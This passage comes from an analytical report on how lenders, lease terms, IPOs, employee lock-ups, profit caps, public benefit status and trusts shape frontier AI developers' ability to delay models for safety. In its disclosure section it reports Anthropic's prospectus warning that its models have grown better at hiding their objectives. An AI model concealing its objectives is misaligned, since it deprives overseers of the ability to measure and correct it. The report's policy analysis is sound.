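Oracle then sent the developer a notice of force majeure, the legal term for an event outside a company's control that may excuse it from a contract. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) explains that the notice reserved Oracle's right to pay later without cancelling the lease. Even so, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose, and its bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Investors also briefly demanded higher returns on the debt of other data centres that Oracle planned to rent. An AI developer that asked for time to run safety tests might get a similar reaction if investors doubted its reasons.

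OpenAI's payments to Oracle depend partly on money OpenAI hasn't raised yet, which makes Oracle's position worse. If a delay made OpenAI's investors hesitate, Oracle could have to repay its lenders without reliable payments from its largest customer. Oracle's lenders therefore have a stake in OpenAI's growth even though they have no contract with OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that Oracle or its lenders used this position to make OpenAI train or release a model sooner. In New Mexico, it was the builder that wanted more time. Oracle or its lenders could have pressed OpenAI in private, but a builder also has reason to avoid a fight with its main customer.

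### Chips as collateral at xAI

Elon Musk's xAI was an early user of the structure that Anthropic's lenders adopted. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that a financing vehicle would raise about $20 billion to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Up to $12.5 billion would be debt secured by the chips, and the rest would be equity.

The equity gives lenders some of the protection that Broadcom's backstop provides in Anthropic's case. If xAI stopped paying and the chips lost a third of their value, the vehicle's shareholders could absorb the whole loss without the lenders losing anything. Nvidia reportedly planned to invest up to $2 billion of the equity, so it too would help pay for chips it was selling.

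xAI had also borrowed $5 billion in the middle of 2025, with some of the debt paying 12.5% interest. That is well above the 8.5% on Anthropic's riskiest tranche, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. xAI borrowed a year earlier, when lenders had less experience with such loans, and the collateral and terms were different.

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and now rents out capacity in its Colossus data centres. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth up to $45 billion and runs until May 2029, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. SpaceX could therefore train fewer models of its own and still earn money from its chips. But if it rented the spare chips to a rival, the rival might use them to train more capable models, and the industry as a whole wouldn't slow down.

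### How a company can break a loan agreement without missing a payment

A maintenance covenant is a financial test that a borrower has to pass regularly, often every quarter. Suppose a builder has 150 a year left after running costs and owes its lenders 120 a year in interest and repayments. The covenant requires this income to be at least 1.2 times these payments, and the ratio is 1.25. If a customer that supplies 5% of the income stops paying, the ratio falls to 1.19. The builder can still pay its lenders in full and have 22.5 left, but it has broken the covenant.

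Construction loans also often have a completion deadline. If a data centre isn't ready in time, the lenders may refuse to lend more and the future tenant may be able to end its lease. *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes the financing of AI as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and payments due at milestones. One failure can expose the backers and insurers to losses.

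A default trigger is any event that lets lenders demand the rest of their money early, such as missing a payment. Breaking a covenant or defaulting on a different loan can also be a trigger. Anthropic faces a similar risk on its $125.2 billion lease of Broadcom's equipment. KSL reports that certain failures to pay or meet other obligations could make a substantial part of the rent due immediately. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

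Nothing in the public accounts of that lease suggests that pausing a model would itself count as a failure to perform. But if a long delay left Anthropic unable to pay one quarter's rent, it might at once owe the rent for many later quarters too.

CoreWeave's history gives a better idea of what lenders do when a borrower breaks its promises. In early 2023, when few people had heard of the company, Blackstone's leaders debated whether to lend it billions of dollars, according to Campbell's *How CoreWeave's Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. CoreWeave's debt grew from about $8 billion at the end of 2024 to about $19 billion by September 2025.

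In its 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave disclosed that it had broken terms of a $7.6 billion loan led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. These were technical defaults, which are breaches of terms other than the obligation to pay. The Financial Times linked them to CoreWeave's expansion into Europe. The lenders waived the defaults and changed the terms.

In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a contractor was behind schedule on a data centre. The affected customer agreed to a later delivery date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. At the end of the year, CoreWeave's lenders also relaxed the terms of a $2.6 billion loan that paid for equipment to serve OpenAI. They lowered the required minimum cash balance and postponed the first test of whether income covered debt payments.

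In both cases the lenders chose to be flexible, probably because forcing a fast-growing borrower into default would have cost them more. But neither breach involved a loss of customers. Lenders might be less willing to forgive a breach caused by a safety delay if they thought the lost revenue wouldn't come back.

### Debt can slow a company too

When a company breaches a loan covenant, its lenders can change how it spends merely by threatening to demand repayment. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, measured this effect by comparing companies that narrowly broke a covenant with companies that narrowly kept one. These companies should be similar in other ways, so a sharp difference in their investment is probably due to the breach.

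After a breach, companies cut their quarterly investment by about 1% of their capital, or 13% of what they would normally invest. The cuts were concentrated in companies where lenders had the most reason to distrust the managers or knew the least about them. This is good evidence that lenders can restrain spending without owning shares or winning a vote, and can limit some of the gambling that risk shifting predicts.

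Oracle hasn't reported a breach, but a 13% cut to its maximum planned spending for 2027 would be about $12 billion. Losing that much construction could delay some training runs. However, the 13% estimate comes mostly from much smaller companies in ordinary industries, and a builder may have signed contracts that leave little to cut. The estimate also doesn't apply to Anthropic's chip vehicle, which owns racks and collects rent but has no other investments to cut.

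A slowdown caused by lenders would come when money was short, whether or not models were dangerous at the time. Lenders would also have little reason to protect safety work. They would want to keep whatever brought in cash soonest, so they might cancel a data centre due in two years but still want a finished model on sale next month. If CoreWeave built less, its customers could look for compute elsewhere.

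Lenders' doubts have slowed some borrowers much more than others. Epoch AI argued in August 2026 that a shortage of finance was unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Problems with Oracle's loan became public the following month, but Anthropic's $63 billion deal came after that. So far, lenders seem to have kept lending but become more selective about whom they fund and which guarantees they want.

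### Contract terms that would allow a delay

No publicly known contract between a developer and its lenders or landlords lets the developer pay less, or later, because of a safety delay. Anthropic has published many of its agreements, but Rijo notes that large parts are redacted, so they could contain such a term. Three kinds of relief seem possible, and parts of them already appear in contracts written for other reasons.

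#### Paying the rent later

Anthropic can already postpone some rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, instead of cash, to cover quarterly payments on the $125.2 billion lease. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, and Broadcom may be able to convert them into Anthropic shares.

If Anthropic paid the lease evenly over five years, each quarterly payment would be about $6.3 billion. Postponing one payment for three years at 9% interest would turn it into a debt of about $8.2 billion. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, which would raise the debt to about $9.2 billion. Postponing payment is expensive, but it could keep cash in the company during a delay.

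Anthropic may lose the right to pay with notes when it needs it most, because the same defaults that make future rent due at once can also limit it. A developer that uses the notes early, while it can still pay, is much more likely to benefit from them than one that waits for a crisis.

A reserve inside the chip vehicle would be more dependable. The vehicle could borrow an extra $2 billion at the start and keep it to pay lenders if Anthropic postponed a quarter's rent for safety reasons. If it borrowed at 6% and earned 4% on low-risk investments, the reserve would cost about $40 million a year. Anthropic would presumably pay this through slightly higher rent, and would still have to refill the reserve afterwards. The lenders would receive every payment on time, so they would have little reason to object.

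#### An exception for safety delays

A loan agreement could also require lenders to disregard revenue losses from a safety delay when they test a covenant. In the builder example, they might keep counting the missing 7.5 of income for 90 days, which would hold the ratio at 1.25. This would suit CoreWeave or Oracle better than Anthropic, whose chip lenders rely mainly on rent and Broadcom's support.

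Lenders would worry that a failing company would describe its problems as a safety delay. They use covenants to learn of trouble while there is still money to save, and an exception would delay that warning by three months. They could limit how often a borrower may use the exception, ban dividends while it lasts and ask an independent evaluator to confirm the danger. They would probably also charge more interest.

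Borrowers can ask for a waiver after a breach, as CoreWeave did, so agreeing on the exception in advance mostly adds certainty. Managers deciding whether to delay a model would know that lenders couldn't use the delay to renegotiate the loan. Without the exception, they would have to guess how patient the lenders would be, perhaps while a rival was releasing a better product.

The broadest existing way out of a compute contract is the 90-day notice clause in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which Anthropic could use without proving that its reason was safety. But SpaceX can also use the clause to take the chips back. A contract with such a clause would be hard to borrow against, because few lenders would make a five-year loan secured by rent that might stop after three months. Apollo named "contracted cash flows" first among the qualities that make compute attractive to investors.

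#### Relief when a government orders a pause

A contract can more easily make an exception for a delay ordered by a government than for a voluntary one, because the developer can't invent a government order to escape its debts. Many contracts already excuse delays that neither side could control. A developer would struggle to use such a clause if it chose to wait for its own reasons, but would have a better case if a new law required the delay.

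Even then, the developer might owe rent. Equipment leases often contain a "hell or high water" clause, which makes the tenant pay whatever happens, and lenders like such clauses because the rent repays their loans. A developer would therefore need a separate term suspending the rent, and somebody would have to cover the missing payments.

The cost would be large because a government pause would affect many developers at once. If their rent stopped, the vehicles would all miss payments, and Broadcom and Google could face claims on several backstops at the same time. Lenders who expected this would charge all developers more or refuse to include the term. A government could instead lend developers the money for rent during the pause. Covering 90 days of rent in the coming year would require about $17.4 billion for Anthropic's compute alone, and taxpayers would lose money if the company never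 recovered.

Such relief could also discourage voluntary delays, because a developer that paused early on its own evidence would keep paying full rent, while one that waited for an order would get relief. Lenders could reduce this problem by extending the same relief to a developer that paused first if a regulator later confirmed the danger.

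## Does selling shares to the public make slowing down harder?

Public shareholders, unlike lenders, have no right to be repaid on a fixed date, so money from a listing makes a safety delay easier to afford. But a listing also gives the company a daily market price, which affects the value of its employees' shares, how investors judge its managers and how cheaply it can raise more money. Three developers had to weigh these effects in 2026, and one decided to wait.

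### Two listings and a postponement

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, listed on 12 June at $135 a share and raised $85 billion. The shares climbed to about $225 within two weeks but had fallen to $108 by the end of July, according to 金融界's *AI独角兽IPO盛宴按下暂停键* (2026). In September, Musk still backed the call for a slowdown. His endorsement is weak evidence of what he would do if a delay were expensive. SpaceX's share price also depends on rockets and satellites, and Musk has enough votes to overrule other shareholders.

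Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion from the public at $83 a share, and a private placement with selected investors raised another $26 billion. Anthropic would need about $22 billion to get through 90 days without revenue in the coming year, so the combined $107.3 billion would cover almost five such delays. The company may have received somewhat less, because its October prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their shares in the offering.

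OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but within weeks it was leaning towards a listing in 2027. Its advisers had warned that small investors might lack enthusiasm after SpaceX's shares fell, according to a New York Times report cited in *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年* (杨, 2026). They told Altman he could wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower one, and he refused to accept less. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its last private round, but a broker's report quoted by 金融界 put its value closer to $700 billion or $800 billion.

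In September, Altman gave a different reason. He said this would be an "ill-advised moment" to list, "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate on it.

The September safety alarm can't have been the original reason for the delay, because OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks earlier. The alarm may still have turned a likely delay into a definite one. Since both reasons supported waiting, we can't tell from the decision how much each of them counted. Anthropic listed despite the same alarm and much the same markets, which suggests that the alarm alone didn't force a developer to wait.

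OpenAI's next steps could be more informative. Altman's explanation would look much stronger if investors offered $1 trillion and he still refused because the safety work was unfinished, and weaker if OpenAI listed as soon as it could get the price it wanted. Outsiders will find his explanation hard to check because he hasn't named a safety condition that OpenAI must meet before it lists.

Whatever his motive, Altman made a serious argument for staying private, which was that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do the safety work "as a private company". But OpenAI's private investors want profits too, and in 2023 its employees had enough at stake in unlisted shares to help defeat the board. Staying private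 spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price and quarterly results, but it also leaves the company dependent on private investors for much of the $278 billion it expected to need by 2030. Postponing the IPO may therefore have given OpenAI more freedom to slow down while making a slowdown harder to fund.

### How much should a delay move the share price?

Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, expects investors to put pressure on a company if its safety decisions lower its share price. The legal experts NPR interviewed said such pressure could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model.

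The direct cost of a short delay should barely move the share price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on their second day and that there are about 13.4 billion of them, which makes the company worth about $1.18 trillion. Holding back a finished model for a quarter might cost about $8 billion in lost growth, which is close to a worst case but only 0.7% of the company's value.

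A larger fall would mean that investors had inferred something else from the delay. Because they can't see the test results, they might guess that customers were leaving for good, or that the model didn't work and "safety" was an excuse.

Investors can react strongly when a developer seems to be falling behind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, a 2026 paper, records a 35.1% fall in the shares of Zhipu AI, a listed Chinese developer, after a rival released Kimi K3. Other important news broke over the same days, so the release may explain only part of the fall.

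New model releases also tend to lift AI shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by leading developers. Over the three days around a release, the American shares most closely tied to AI beat the least closely tied by about 1.1%, after an adjustment for the wider market. The gap was only about 0.3% for releases by smaller developers. These figures cover many companies, so they don't measure how much a developer's own shares gain from a release or would lose from a delay.

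Shareholders' expectations also matter. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that five analysts who recommended Anthropic's shares on the first day had an average price target of about $116, and some investors already worried that its growth was slowing. That target implies a gain of nearly a third, and shareholders who hope for that much are easy to disappoint. But Axios suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. If the price already allows for some costly caution, a delay will surprise shareholders less.

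### When the staff own the shares

Ordinary shareholders can't remove Anthropic's management, because the founders and a trust control the votes. A fall in the share price would therefore put pressure on the company mainly through its employees.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, or about $44 million each on average, though the holdings are surely very uneven. If the share price fell by 10%, they would lose $23.2 billion on paper, four times the $5.8 billion that Anthropic might lose by leaving all its research chips idle for 90 days. The employees who have to recommend a delay might therefore see it as very expensive, even if the company could easily afford it.

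How much a temporary fall matters to them depends on when they plan to sell. Most companies that list make existing holders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period. Anthropic's lock-up lets holders sell in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and MarketWatch lists the later stages.

| When holders may sell | Additional shares they may sell |
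|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors who aren't founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |

The later stages include shares held by investors and business partners as well as staff. At $88.30 each, the 1.7 billion shares in the last row would be worth about $150 billion. Holders can sell more shares after each later set of results, until they can sell all of them.

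The earlier worked example shows why these dates could matter. A developer without debt is worth 80 if it waits and 75 on average if it releases immediately. Suppose investors, who can't see the test results, take a delay as bad news and value the company at only 60 until it ends. An employee who sells a quarter of their shares at that valuation and keeps the rest until the company is valued at 80 gets an average valuation of 75. That matches the average from an immediate release, whenever they sell. An employee who plans to sell more than a quarter of their shares before the delay ends would therefore prefer an immediate release, even though waiting makes the company more valuable.

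Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, similarly found that spending on research and on buildings and equipment grew more slowly at listed American companies in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares and options vested. Shares vest when an executive gains full ownership of them and can usually sell. The companies also gave investors more optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain the pattern.

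Safety research is an obvious candidate for such a cut. The same executive would have a reason to bring a release forward, or at least to announce a delay only after the shares were sold. Anthropic has moved the start of its next big pretraining run to January, when two of the dates in the table fall. If new test results justified a further delay that month, some of the people discussing it could be about to sell shares.

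But selling shares also reduces the pressure. An employee who has sold half of their shares loses much less if the price falls, and can more easily afford to resign in protest. The founders each hold more than $20 billion of shares, so they have less reason to care about small changes in their wealth. They have also promised to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). However, the promise is voluntary, and founders who want to give as much money as possible may still care a great deal about the price.

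### The day after the call for a slowdown

Investors had their first chance to react to Amodei's essay, and to Altman and Musk's support for it, on Monday 14 September 2026. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell much more, with Nvidia closing down 3.3% and its competitor AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

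Shares in several of the companies that buy those chips rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Luria, the analyst who doubted that the slowdown was real, told Roytburg that a genuine one would let these companies stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell.

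Other news also moved prices that day. Oil was above $100 a barrel, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, found it hard to tell how much of the early fall was due to AI. The contrast between the two groups is more informative than the overall fall, because oil prices and an expected rate rise don't easily explain why Nvidia fell while its largest customers rose.

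Investors therefore don't seem to treat every slowdown as bad for the companies involved, and they may welcome a shared one that saves money on chips. Primack mentions a cynical version of this argument, that slower development would improve Anthropic's accounts by cutting its compute bill. Anthropic's long contracts limit these savings. A company that slowed down alone would also lose ground to its rivals, but none of the leaders had proposed slowing down alone.

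Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time. The closest substitute was SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, whose shares fell 10% in Tokyo in September, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing that same weekend. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that SoftBank's shares had already fallen by as much as 13% in June, when the news was only that OpenAI might postpone its listing. The September fall may therefore have had more to do with the listing than with slower development.

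### What happens to companies after they list

Companies choose whether to list, so differences between listed and private companies may not be caused by listing. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the stock market falls in the weeks after they file. Because these market swings have little to do with the quality of a company's research, Bernstein used them to isolate the effect of listing.

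Newly listed companies produced about as many patents as before, but later inventors cited them less often, which suggests the research had become less original. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new people and buying inventions from outside.

If AI developers follow the same pattern, a listing could weaken safety research by encouraging experienced researchers to leave and the rest to choose projects less likely to fail. It could also weaken research into more capable models in the same way, unintentionally slowing the developer down. A developer might find it harder to buy safety work from outside than to buy a patent, because much of that work requires access to its unreleased models. Patents don't directly measure whether listed companies become less patient about releasing products.

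*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to good opportunities. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as we would expect if managers were trying to protect their short-term results.

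This kind of pressure could make a listed AI developer slower to train its next model but quicker to release the one it has. Safety teams and data centres both cost money now and bring benefits later, so managers worried about the next set of results might cut both, and having fewer data centres would slow training. A finished model can bring in revenue straight away, so the same managers would want to release it soon.

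There are good reasons to doubt that the investment result applies to frontier AI. Most of the private companies in the study were small and closely held, unlike OpenAI. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, found the opposite in the American natural gas industry, where listed companies responded more to new opportunities. Private companies often sold the most expensive projects to listed ones, probably because they couldn't raise enough money themselves. Frontier AI is at least as expensive as gas drilling, and Alphabet's plan to spend $300 billion in 2027 doesn't suggest that being listed has made it reluctant to invest.

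### Disclosure and lawsuits

A listing forces a company to disclose much more about itself. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its compute contracts, its cash and the share of its revenue that came from customers who broke its rules. Outsiders have to rely on leaked figures to estimate how long OpenAI could afford to wait.

The prospectus also contains more than 90 pages of risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Its models now do a growing part of its research, including safety research, and have become better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment might therefore decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

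These warnings are useful to the public, but they also protect Anthropic, because an investor who has read them can't easily claim later that the company hid the danger. Disclosure rules exist mainly to help investors value shares, so they deal best with dangers that would cost the company money, and they don't require a company to make its models safer.

Regular reporting also makes it hard to delay a model quietly. Listed American companies usually publish results every quarter, and managers then answer analysts' questions. Managers who have told investors to expect a launch can't repeat that once they know testing will postpone it. The delay then becomes public, perhaps before the company can explain the problem without revealing a dangerous weakness.

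Shareholders can sue a company whose misleading statements have cost them money. The threat of such lawsuits does more to discourage companies from hiding problems than from delaying a release. American courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith, so a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed merely because a safety delay reduced profits. Managers would face much greater legal risk if they hid alarming test results, released the model and then saw the shares collapse. But the damages would go to shareholders, and people harmed by the model would have to bring their own cases.

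### What stands behind Amodei's pledge?

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe and that people could still control them. According to NPR, he also said the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

Anthropic has enough cash to keep the promise for now, and its founders can outvote impatient shareholders on general matters. In Bernstein's study, the originality of research fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, which offers some support for the idea that secure managers can resist the market. Amodei's sister Daniela chairs Anthropic's board. But voting control doesn't protect the value of the staff's shares, and it leaves the founders free to change their minds.

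Nobody outside the company could easily enforce the pledge. Amodei didn't name a test that a model must pass or say who has to be confident in it. Shareholders could try to sue if Anthropic later rushed out a model, but they would have to show that the pledge was misleading when Amodei made it. A sincere pledge that he later abandoned might not count as misleading. They would also need to have lost money, so they would have no case if the rushed release raised the share price. Even a successful lawsuit would probably come too late to stop the release.

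The board has more direct power because it can dismiss Amodei, and the trust elects most of the board's members. Ma reports that in September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. The evaluators couldn't block a release, but they could reveal a broken promise by telling the public that a model had gone out despite worrying results. Employees could do the same by resigning publicly, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did that month.

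The pledge also allows very rapid development. Amodei told CNBC that AI's help with research was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60, and that Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90. By his comparison, the company is moving at less than half the speed it could, but still 50% faster than before.

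## Do profit caps, benefit corporations and trusts protect a decision to wait?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit investors' influence through legal arrangements that are harder to abandon than a chief executive's promise. OpenAI capped its investors' profits until 2025, and a nonprofit still controls it. Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose most of its directors. Both companies are also public benefit corporations. A profit cap limits what owners can gain from hurrying. The other arrangements change who makes decisions and what they may consider.

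### How a cap changes the decision

In the earlier release-or-wait example, releasing a model immediately yields 100 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. If waiting yields 70, a debt-free owner releases, because the expected value of releasing is 75. Suppose a cap limits the owner's return to K, and a nonprofit receives anything above it. If K is between 70 and 100, releasing is worth 0.75K to the owner and waiting is still worth 70. The owner therefore waits if K is below about 93.

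A profit cap encourages waiting only if it is lower than what the owner could realistically earn by hurrying. A cap of 95 slightly reduces the owner's payout without changing the decision, and a cap above 100 has no effect.

A high cap can still change the owner's decision if much of the expected return from releasing comes from a small chance of a very large payoff. Suppose waiting yields 100, while releasing first has a 74% chance of yielding 100, a 1% chance of yielding 10,000 and a 25% chance of yielding nothing. Releasing is worth 174 on average, of which 100 comes from the 1% chance. A cap of 1,000 reduces the average to 84, which is less than the 100 from waiting, so the owner waits.

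The nonprofit that receives the excess may now be the one with a reason to hurry. With a cap of 90 in the first example, it gets 10 if an immediate release succeeds, or 7.5 on average after allowing for the chance of failure, and nothing if the company waits. A nonprofit that controlled the company and cared only about its income would therefore choose to release immediately.

Pledging to give away a fixed share of one's wealth doesn't have the same effect as a profit cap. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of theirs, but a founder who keeps a fifth of the gains still does better by releasing (15) than by waiting (14). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), but this doesn't have the effect of a cap either.

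The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is closer to a cap. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above an extreme level, such as 1% of the world's economic output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's sales were running at less than $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Shareholders would keep their votes and directors would keep their powers. Companies might agree to the clause because it would probably never cost them anything, but for the same reason it would hardly affect decisions about ordinary releases.

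### OpenAI's cap and the need for money

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until March 2019, when it created a for-profit arm to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and said it expected lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose one of those first investors expected to make ten times their money from a successful early release and seven times from waiting. Only a cap below about 9.3 times would have made waiting more attractive, so the actual cap would have had no effect. It could have mattered only to an investor counting on far larger gains, as in the jackpot example. OpenAI thought such gains were possible, so the cap had some purpose, but it did little to discourage rushing a release for smaller gains.

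The cap may have started to limit some early investors' returns just before OpenAI removed it. An investor who bought in when the company was worth $1 billion, and whose percentage stake was later halved by new share sales, would have made 100 times their money once the company was worth $200 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. OpenAI had also reportedly weakened the cap before removing it. The Economist wrote in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

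OpenAI removed its profit cap because it needed more money. Investors who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company didn't restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI said that investors providing this much money wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank then set a deadline of its own, which put another $20 billion at risk.

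The restructuring brought in the rest of SoftBank's money, which made OpenAI better able to afford a delay, but it also gave investors more to gain from faster development.

### Will investors fund a cap that binds?

OpenAI's experience seems to support the claim that investors won't fund a company whose profit cap is low enough to matter. But the lenders who financed Anthropic's chips accept returns limited to interest, however successful Anthropic becomes, because they have collateral and, in most cases, Broadcom's backstop. Shareholders have neither, so they need large gains from the companies that succeed to make up for those that fail.

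The lowest profit cap investors can accept depends on the risk. An investor who thinks a company has one chance in 100 of succeeding needs a success to return 100 times their money to break even, but only twice their money if the chance is one in two. OpenAI's first cap might therefore have been reasonable in 2019, and investors could probably have accepted a much lower one by 2025.

In the worked example, a cap of 90 makes the investor choose 70 instead of an average of 75. That should make the shares about 7% less valuable, which is a reason to pay less for them, not to refuse them. But a real cap also limits investors' profits when a company earns them safely. If careful testing led to a product worth 500, the investor would still get only 90. Nobody has found an easy way to cap only the profits that come from rushing.

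A profit cap puts a developer at a disadvantage in raising money, because investors can buy uncapped shares in a rival. A developer that needs a few hundred million dollars might find enough investors who share its aims, but one that needs tens of billions probably can't. A cap that applied to all developers would remove this disadvantage.

### What replaced OpenAI's cap

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation (a restructuring of its ownership) in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for ordinary shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26%, which would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's last private valuation. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

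The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed this on conditions. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Delaware required those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. In the worked example, directors who followed that rule and counted the 200 of damage to outsiders would wait. But the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and directors who trust OpenAI more than its rivals could decide that this requires speed.

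California's agreement with OpenAI also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power protects a delay more directly than anything else in these arrangements, because the committee can use it without first replacing directors or winning a shareholder vote.

The foundation's independence is less certain because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". They don't own the foundation's shares personally, but a higher share price gives them more money for causes they care about. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026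 and can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote.

The state attorneys general can enforce the conditions, but only if they learn that something is wrong. Others have struggled to intervene. Elon Musk, who had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring, and the new structure was still in place in November 2026, after the case had gone to trial. If a large donor with Musk's wealth couldn't preserve the old arrangement, members of the public have little chance of enforcing the new one.

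Even a clear legal power may fail in practice, as it did when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced the board to reinstate Altman in 2023. A committee that stopped one release would provoke less opposition than a board that dismissed a popular chief executive, but it would still need the staff to carry out its decision.

### What a benefit corporation has to do

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company seriously affects, and the public purpose in its charter. The law doesn't fix how much weight each should get. A court will normally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a reasonable person could make.

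Directors of a benefit corporation are therefore fairly safe from shareholders' lawsuits whether they accept lower profits to test a model for longer or release it after considering the dangers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them directly accountable to it.

Benefit status probably matters more if someone tries to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Musk's high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of his plans. The directors of a benefit corporation could refuse a buyer who planned to release models without enough testing.

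Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. At a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's share price just after its listing, fewer than 23,000 shares would be enough. Someone harmed by a model could sue over the harm, but couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose.

The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) promises a report every year and includes comments from the trust, which gives the trustees a regular chance to object in public. But Anthropic chooses how to measure its own success, and an annual report may come too late to affect a particular release.

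A company can also give up its benefit status. According to CNBC, Musk's xAI, a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it. This would be harder for Anthropic, because several groups must agree to changes in its structure. The other listed benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so their experience offers little guidance.

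### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
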